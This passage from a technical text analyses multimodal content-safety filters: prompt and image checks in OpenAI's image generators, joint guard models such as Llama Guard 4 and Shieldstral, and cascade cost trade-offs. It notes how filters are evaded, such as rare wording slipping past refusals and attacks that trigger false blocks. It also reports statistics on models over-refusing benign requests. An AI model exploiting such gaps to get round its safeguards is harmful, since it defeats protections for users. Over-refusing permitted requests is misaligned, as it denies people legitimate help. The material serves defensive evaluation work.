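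Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training to steady its output. If 15 tokens score −3 and one alarming word scores 8, the average is (15 × −3 + 8) / 16, or about −2.3. The formula used by toxicity classifiers converts this to a score of 0.09, which is too low to stop the answer. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight has the same effect and requires storing only one number.

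They also changed how they train the probe. Two answers can begin identically even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Their method gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the beginning can keep a low score.

### Single frames and whole videos

Live video leaves less time for a check. McDowell reports that in testing of Runway's system, the input check stopped the worst content, but borderline prompts sometimes got through and produced glimpses of nudity before the frame check halted the stream.

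Checking frames separately also recreates the problem of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. For example, one frame might show a man stirring a powder into a glass, another a woman drinking, and a third the same woman asleep on a sofa. The powder could be sugar and the woman could be napping, but the sequence suggests that he drugged her.

Runway checks the complete video, so it can take the order of events into account. This check can stop a harmful video from spreading, but it happens too late to protect the person who has just watched the stream.

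### Blocking before and after an image is generated

A service that generates images can block the prompt, the finished picture or both. Blocking the prompt saves the computation needed to make the picture, while checking the picture catches harmful results that weren't apparent from the prompt.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes both methods for the image generator that the company built into ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can first refuse to start the generator. If it doesn't, text and image classifiers check the prompt and any uploads. After generation, classifiers check the picture for child abuse material, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies also checks it.

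OpenAI measured the filters with and without the chat model's refusals. "Unsafe" is the share of tests in which the output broke the rules, and "over-blocked" is the share in which the system turned down an acceptable request.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe: filters only | Unsafe: with refusals | Over-blocked: filters only | Over-blocked: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
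| Automated tests | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the refusals prevented some unsafe pictures but more than doubled over-blocking. They made little difference to either on the realistic scenarios. Those scenarios covered a range of safety categories, so the 7% is not the share of everyday pictures that break OpenAI's rules.

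OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each of the two filters contributes. The company used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had an AI grader identify the pictures that broke the rules, and worked out which filter would have caught each one. The product also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
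|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 forbidden pictures that the image check missed, and the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed, so using both is clearly worthwhile. Both checks missed 27 pictures, more than the roughly 20 expected if their misses were unrelated, which suggests that some cases are difficult for both.

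The filters' recall was lower in thinking mode, but in both modes slightly under 1% of all the generated images broke the rules and escaped the filters. Thinking mode more often turned a forbidden request into an acceptable image, so the filters had fewer images to catch.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, the September 2026 successor, OpenAI added a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. The prompt "Show him being led away in handcuffs" is harmless with a photograph of a friend who wants a joke birthday card, but potentially defamatory with a photograph of a local politician. Checking the prompt and the photograph separately can't distinguish the two cases.

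On OpenAI's adversarial prompts, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed the user a forbidden picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. Among requests that didn't lead to a safe picture, the first version's system blocked more than 99% of the sexual ones and about 78% of those involving crime and other wrongdoing, though the published percentages imply that only about seven pictures in the wrongdoing category got through. Unlike nudity, which is visible in a picture, wrongdoing may depend on what the picture explains.

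Even a low failure rate matters when a system produces many images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in 10,000 came from a prompt as difficult as those in the test, and 1% of those prompts produced a forbidden picture that escaped the filters, users would see about 4,000 such pictures a week.

Checks on wording are particularly easy to evade, while a check of the finished picture doesn't depend on which words produced it. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, researchers who had reported a problematic prompt to OpenAI believed that the company's first attempt to block it was easy to get around. Text-only safeguards may also leave a concept available in a model's image output. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025)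 trained models to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models refused 89% of requests that used the usual word but only 24% of those that used a rare expression.

### Pictures with words in them

Modern image generators can draw legible text, so a service that checks only the image or only the text in it can miss harmful outputs. An image classifier for gore and nudity would miss a threat written on a plain poster. An OCR audit can catch the threat, but it would pass a pornographic picture captioned "Happy birthday".

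OpenAI warned in 2025 that, without safeguards, its image generator could produce schematics and instructions for making weapons. For Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to review pictures such as infographics about dangerous substances. In limited cases, the expert found them accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then tested the monitor that applies its biological-risk policy to images, using 772 pictures in that category. It reports recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards but doesn't give the figures.

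To test Images 2.5's knowledge of biology and hacking, OpenAI had the model write its reasoning and final answer inside an image. OpenAI then graded the final answer with the same criteria it uses for text models.

Separate image and text checks still don't cover everything in a diagram. OCR can extract the labels but lose the arrows that show the order of the steps, and an image classifier may recognise a flowchart without reading the steps. The filter has to interpret the words, the drawing and their arrangement together, as it does with an uploaded meme.

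## Classifiers that read image and text together

Joint classifiers, which receive the image and the text together, are now mostly small VLMs retrained to judge content.

### One network for both inputs

A joint classifier combines the vectors for image patches and words into one sequence. The network repeatedly updates each vector using the others, a process called attention. Attention calculates how much one vector influences another by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The vector for "falling" can therefore change depending on whether the picture shows a rooftop or autumn leaves, before the network calculates any score.

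Two separate filters can only add their scores, and no sum could correctly sort the four pairs of captions and pictures with the crowd and the desert. Multiplying a value for the caption by a value for the picture does sort them. For example, "Look how many people love you" could have the value *t* = 1 and "Nobody here is worth talking to" the value *t* = −1, while the crowd has *v* = 1 and the desert *v* = −1. The product *tv* is then 1 for both harmless pairs and −1 for both cruel ones, so a rule that blocks negative products gets all four right. A real network uses long vectors instead of single numbers, but it can learn the same kind of rule.

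The impossibility argument therefore doesn't apply to joint classifiers. But a network is trained only to reproduce its labels, so if the text or the image alone predicts most of them, it can score well without learning how the two interact. In practice, a joint classifier's ability to detect compositional harm depends mainly on its training examples.

### Llama Guard 4: a fixed list of categories

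Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, and Meta made it by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). The system cuts an image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The model then receives a list of 14 harm categories and the conversation, with the image where it appeared. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories.

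Developers can edit the category descriptions, and the wording affects how content is labeled. The default self-harm category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm. The user's remark about falling does none of these, so a guard that interpreted the rooftop message correctly could still label it safe. The model's cheerful answer fits the category better. Llama Guard 4 also receives the user's message when it classifies an answer, so it has the information it needs.

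Llama Guard 4's training data contained three text-only examples for every multimodal one, all labelled by people, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Meta says the model is not designed to classify images without text and doesn't support AI-generated images. The MIIT test consisted of image sets without text, and most of the harmful sets were AI-generated, so the model's very low recall there partly reflects use outside its intended scope.

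### Shieldstral: a question and a score

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, has no fixed list of harm categories. The developer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and can add instructions on how strict to be. The model then applies the question to text, an image or both. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

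Shieldstral doesn't write an explanation. The network calculates a value for each possible next word, and the system uses only the values for "yes" and "no":

*s* = e^(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (e^(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + e^(*z*<sub>no</sub>))

If *z*<sub>yes</sub> is 1.5 and *z*<sub>no</sub> is −0.5, the score is 0.88. The score depends only on the difference between the two values, so this is the same formula that toxicity classifiers use, with *z* = 2. The default threshold is 0.5.

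*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes a training set of about 54.1 million examples, of which 4.5 million involve images. Many of the examples pair the same content with two questions. For example, a message about setting a house on fire gets "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a neighbouring category. This teaches the model to answer the question asked instead of detecting harm in general. The researchers also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a similar one. Adding these rewrites raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set whose policies differed from those in training.

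For material with both an image and text, the researchers asked three questions: whether the image, the text and the combination were unsafe. They labelled the combination unsafe if either part was. Under this rule, the correct answer to all three questions about the rooftop message is no. A network that learned the rule perfectly would miss every S-S-U pair, as would two perfect separate filters.

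Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three multimodal benchmarks, ahead of the next-best guard's 77.6%. At least two of the three, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard, consist of images alone, so the average is weak evidence of how well it judges an image and text in combination. Shieldstral's design lets a developer ask whether an image and text together suggest that someone is at risk, but the training described in the report gives little reason to trust the answer.

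### Reasoning before the verdict

Other guards write an analysis before giving a verdict based on it. To train ShieldVLM, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4o image-text pairs with the correct labels and had it explain the labels in three steps: examine what the text and the image each conveyed, consider the consequences of combining them, and check the result against a list of risks. People reviewed the explanations and added notes where GPT-4o had missed the main issue. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, on 4,238 examples, half of them harmless. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors.

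ShieldVLM's average accuracy on explicit harm was 89.2% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, and 81.9% when it gave the verdict first and then wrote an explanation, which could no longer change the verdict.

Lv and colleagues used a similar method for MiShield, their guard for sets of images. A larger model named three to five people, objects or actions in each picture, described how they were connected across the pictures, and classified the set as harmful or not. The researchers compressed each analysis to three sentences before training, to remove details irrelevant to the verdict.

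GuardReasoner-Omni, which also accepts audio and video, has the most elaborate training process. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026) first trained it to copy analyses that larger models had written for 181,000 examples. They then had it judge each example several times and kept only those it got right some of the time but not always. They trained it further on these with reinforcement learning, giving half a point for a correct verdict on the user's message and half for a correct verdict on the answer.

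Long analyses were penalized only when both verdicts were correct. For example, with a target of 150 tokens and a maximum penalty of 0.2, a correct analysis of 300 tokens scores 1 − 0.2 × tanh(1), or about 0.85. An analysis with one wrong verdict scores 0.5 at any length, so the model has no incentive to cut short its analysis of a hard case. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the average output fell from 280 to 177 tokens, while F1 on users' messages rose from 85.4% to 86.4%.

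That version also averaged 92.4% on benchmarks with images, compared with 76.1% for the older GuardReasoner-VL. The gap may overstate the improvement because four of the five datasets in the average also supplied training examples.

### Two questions about one picture

Training can make a network much better at detecting compositional harm. In Lv and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 45% of the harmful sets and passed 96% of the harmless ones. After further training on 2,294 examples made in the same way as the test, the network, now called MiShield, caught 92% of the harmful sets and passed 90% of the harmless ones.

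Training data can also teach a classifier to rely on the wrong cue. If every rooftop picture in the training set is paired with a message about suicide, the classifier can learn to flag rooftops. Developers can prevent this by also pairing the same picture with a harmless question, and the same message with a harmless picture.

| Training example | Label | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A rooftop and "I've always wondered what falling feels like" | Harmful | – |
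| The same rooftop and "What style of building is this?" | Harmless | Flagging every rooftop |
| A skydiving centre and "I've always wondered what falling feels like" | Harmless | Flagging the sentence |

In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) used the first kind of pairing to train a VLM to refuse harmful requests itself. The training data paired each of 700 photographs with one harmless and one harmful question. After training, the model's safety rate on the SIUO benchmark rose from 26% to 70%, and it refused 7% of harmless requests. A much larger training programme gave a safety rate of 61% and a 42% refusal rate on harmless requests.

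Such pairs are also a good test. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, printed a harmful phrase and a harmless phrase on copies of the same picture. They measured the *correct flip rate*, the share of pairs in which a model labels both versions correctly. A guard that flags everything gets half the labels right but has a correct flip rate of zero. Tossing a coin for each version gives 25%. On 457 pairs, the highest rate for any model and prompt tested was 35%. On 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes in which the picture changed and the text stayed the same, the highest rate was 25%.

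The models could usually describe both the image and the text. One received a picture of a device producing hundred-dollar bills, with the words "look like a million bucks". It identified the device and explained the idiom, but didn't connect them to counterfeiting and called the combination benign.

Training on labels alone also transferred poorly. A classifier trained on one collection of harmful memes had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items) of 80.8% on that collection's test set but only 47.3% on Hateful Memes. Saha and colleagues then rewarded a model for identifying the evidence in the image and the text, connecting it and reaching a consistent verdict. This improved results in 81% of their tests on unfamiliar collections, but the average gain was only 2.5 points.

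### Time and explanations

Shieldstral needs one pass through its network to produce a verdict. GuardReasoner-Omni needs one pass to process the input and then roughly one more for each of its about 177 output tokens, which it generates one at a time. That delay may make GuardReasoner-Omni too slow for live video or streamed answers.

In return, these classifiers give reviewers an explanation. Zhu and colleagues criticise detectors that return only a score, because a reviewer can't check the reason for a flag. When annotators checked 200 of MiShield's results, they judged 84.5% of the analyses reasonable, but a reasonable explanation isn't necessarily the cause of the verdict. ShieldVLM was almost as accurate on compositional harm when trained without reasoning, so its explanations may omit much of what decided those verdicts.

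Jiang and colleagues trained PerceptGuard to give a score and write explanations, and added constraints that link its verdict on each part to its verdict on the whole. In use, it calculates the score in one pass and writes an explanation only on request, which suits a service where people review a small share of the flags.

### Over-blocking

A guard that looks for hidden connections can find ones that aren't there, an error Lv and colleagues call over-composition. MiShield's false alarms included harmless image sets that it flagged as illicit trade or hidden explosives.

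*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures a related problem in general-purpose VLMs. Its over-rejection test has 296 image-text pairs where something sounds dangerous but the combination is benign, such as a violent idiom or a question about a video game. The table shows how often five of the 16 models answered these normally, and how often they responded safely to pairs that were harmful in combination.

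| Model | Safe response to harmful pairs | Normal answer to benign pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest of the 16 models but left more than a third of the benign pairs unanswered. Its reasoning version answered far more of them but was less safe, which looks more like a different threshold for answering than better judgement. Gemini 3 Pro did well on both measures, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed.

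All 13 models that also received a text-only version of each request did worse with the picture, even though the picture should have made these requests easier to recognise as benign. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.5% of the image-text pairs normally, compared with about 98% of the text versions.

These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, and a model can behave differently as a judge. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 96% of the harmless sets in the MIIT test. Still, developers build joint guards from such models, and the guards may show the same tendencies.

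*Omni-UBench* (2026) replaced the harmful content in its examples with meaningless content, then tested guards and general-purpose models on them. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of the examples on average, and a guard called MultiGuard flagged 77%, so both were evidently reacting to something other than the harm. Two guards that generate reasoning before giving a verdict flagged almost none. Attackers can also make joint guards block benign inputs, a weakness that *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) examines in four guards, including ShieldVLM.

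Everyday traffic is much easier to classify than these tests. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard blocked an average of 0.11% to 0.60% of ordinary harmless multimodal queries. The same family of guards wrongly blocked 6% to 15% of text written to provoke false alarms. A developer needs the first figure to estimate the total number of complaints and the second to see which users will make them.

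### A cascade in numbers

Running a large joint classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so a service may use a *cascade*, in which lighter filters handle the clear cases and forward the rest to the classifier. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 image-text messages a day, of which 1,000 are explicitly harmful and 100 are harmful only when the image and text are combined. The lighter filters use 1 unit of compute per message, and the joint classifier uses 50.

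| Message | Cheap filters block | Forward | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Harmful only in combination | 0.1% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Harmless | 0.1% | 4.9% | 95% |

The last two rows are identical because separate filters classify the parts of a compositional message as harmless. The joint classifier catches 90% of the explicit harm it receives and 80% of the compositional harm, and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. Its errors are unrelated to those of the separate filters.

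For each kind of harm, the cascade's recall is *b* + *fr*, where *b* is the share the lightweight filters block, *f* is the share they forward and *r* is the joint classifier's recall on what it receives. For explicit harm, this is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 92.5%. For compositional harm, it is 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.80, or about 4%. Even a perfect joint classifier would raise that only to 5%, because the lightweight filters let the other 95% through without forwarding it.

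The service can catch more only by forwarding messages that look benign. It could choose a fifth of them at random, or use a small router that receives image and text together, costs 1 unit per message, and forwards 10% of the messages the cheap filters would have passed. Suppose that 10% includes 60% of the harmful messages of either kind.

| What the joint classifier receives | Cost (million units) | Explicit harm caught (of 1,000) | Compositional harm caught (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked |
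|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 700 | 0 | 999 |
| Uncertain cases | 3.5 | 925 | 4 | 1,244 |
| Uncertain cases and a random fifth of the rest | 13.0 | 934 | 19 | 2,193 |
| Uncertain cases and the router's choice | 9.2 | 952 | 50 | 1,718 |
| Everything the cheap filters don't block | 50.9 | 970 | 80 | 5,988 |
| Everything, with no cheap filters | 50.0 | 900 | 80 | 4,995 |

The usual cascade, in the second row, looks excellent if the service measures only explicit harm, because it catches more of it than the joint classifier alone at 7% of the cost. The router catches half of the compositional harm for less than a fifth of the full cost, but only because it also receives both the image and the text. The cheap first stage of Anthropic's two-stage system for weapons questions likewise covers the whole exchange.

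Real cascades would probably do somewhat worse. Messages that confuse the low-compute filters are likely to be harder for the joint classifier too. A router would also need good training examples to select a tenth of the traffic that contains 60% of the compositional harm.

### Keeping or replacing the static filters

People often argue for keeping static filters as a first layer because they save money. In this example, nearly all the savings come from messages that pass the filters and skip the joint classifier. The filters block only about 1,700 of the million messages, so sending all the others to the joint classifier costs slightly more than using it alone. A service that wants both the savings and protection against compositional harm needs something like the router.

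Static filters have other advantages. An owner can inspect and correct a blacklist within minutes, and fingerprint matching detects known illegal images with very few false alarms. Harmless material around a harmful part also doesn't change a separate filter's result for that part, but it caused errors in some of the joint guards that Jiang and colleagues tested.

One argument for using a single joint guard is that a static filter's mistakes are final. If a blacklist blocks a question about killing a frozen process, the question never reaches the joint classifier, which might have passed it. Using a single guard also leaves only one policy to maintain, and performance on text need not suffer much. The 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 83.8% on text prompts, compared with 84.3% for the best text-only guard in the same comparison. A joint guard may also make a separate OCR step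 unnecessary, since GuardReasoner-VL, the only multimodal guard in the test by Zhang and colleagues, caught harmful requests in pictures as reliably as typed ones.

The last two rows of the table show that keeping the static filters in front of the joint classifier catches 70 more explicitly harmful messages a day but blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 14 for each extra catch. That many wrongly blocked messages may be acceptable for threats against children but excessive for mild insults, so a service could let the static filters block messages in some categories and only forward them to the joint classifier in others.
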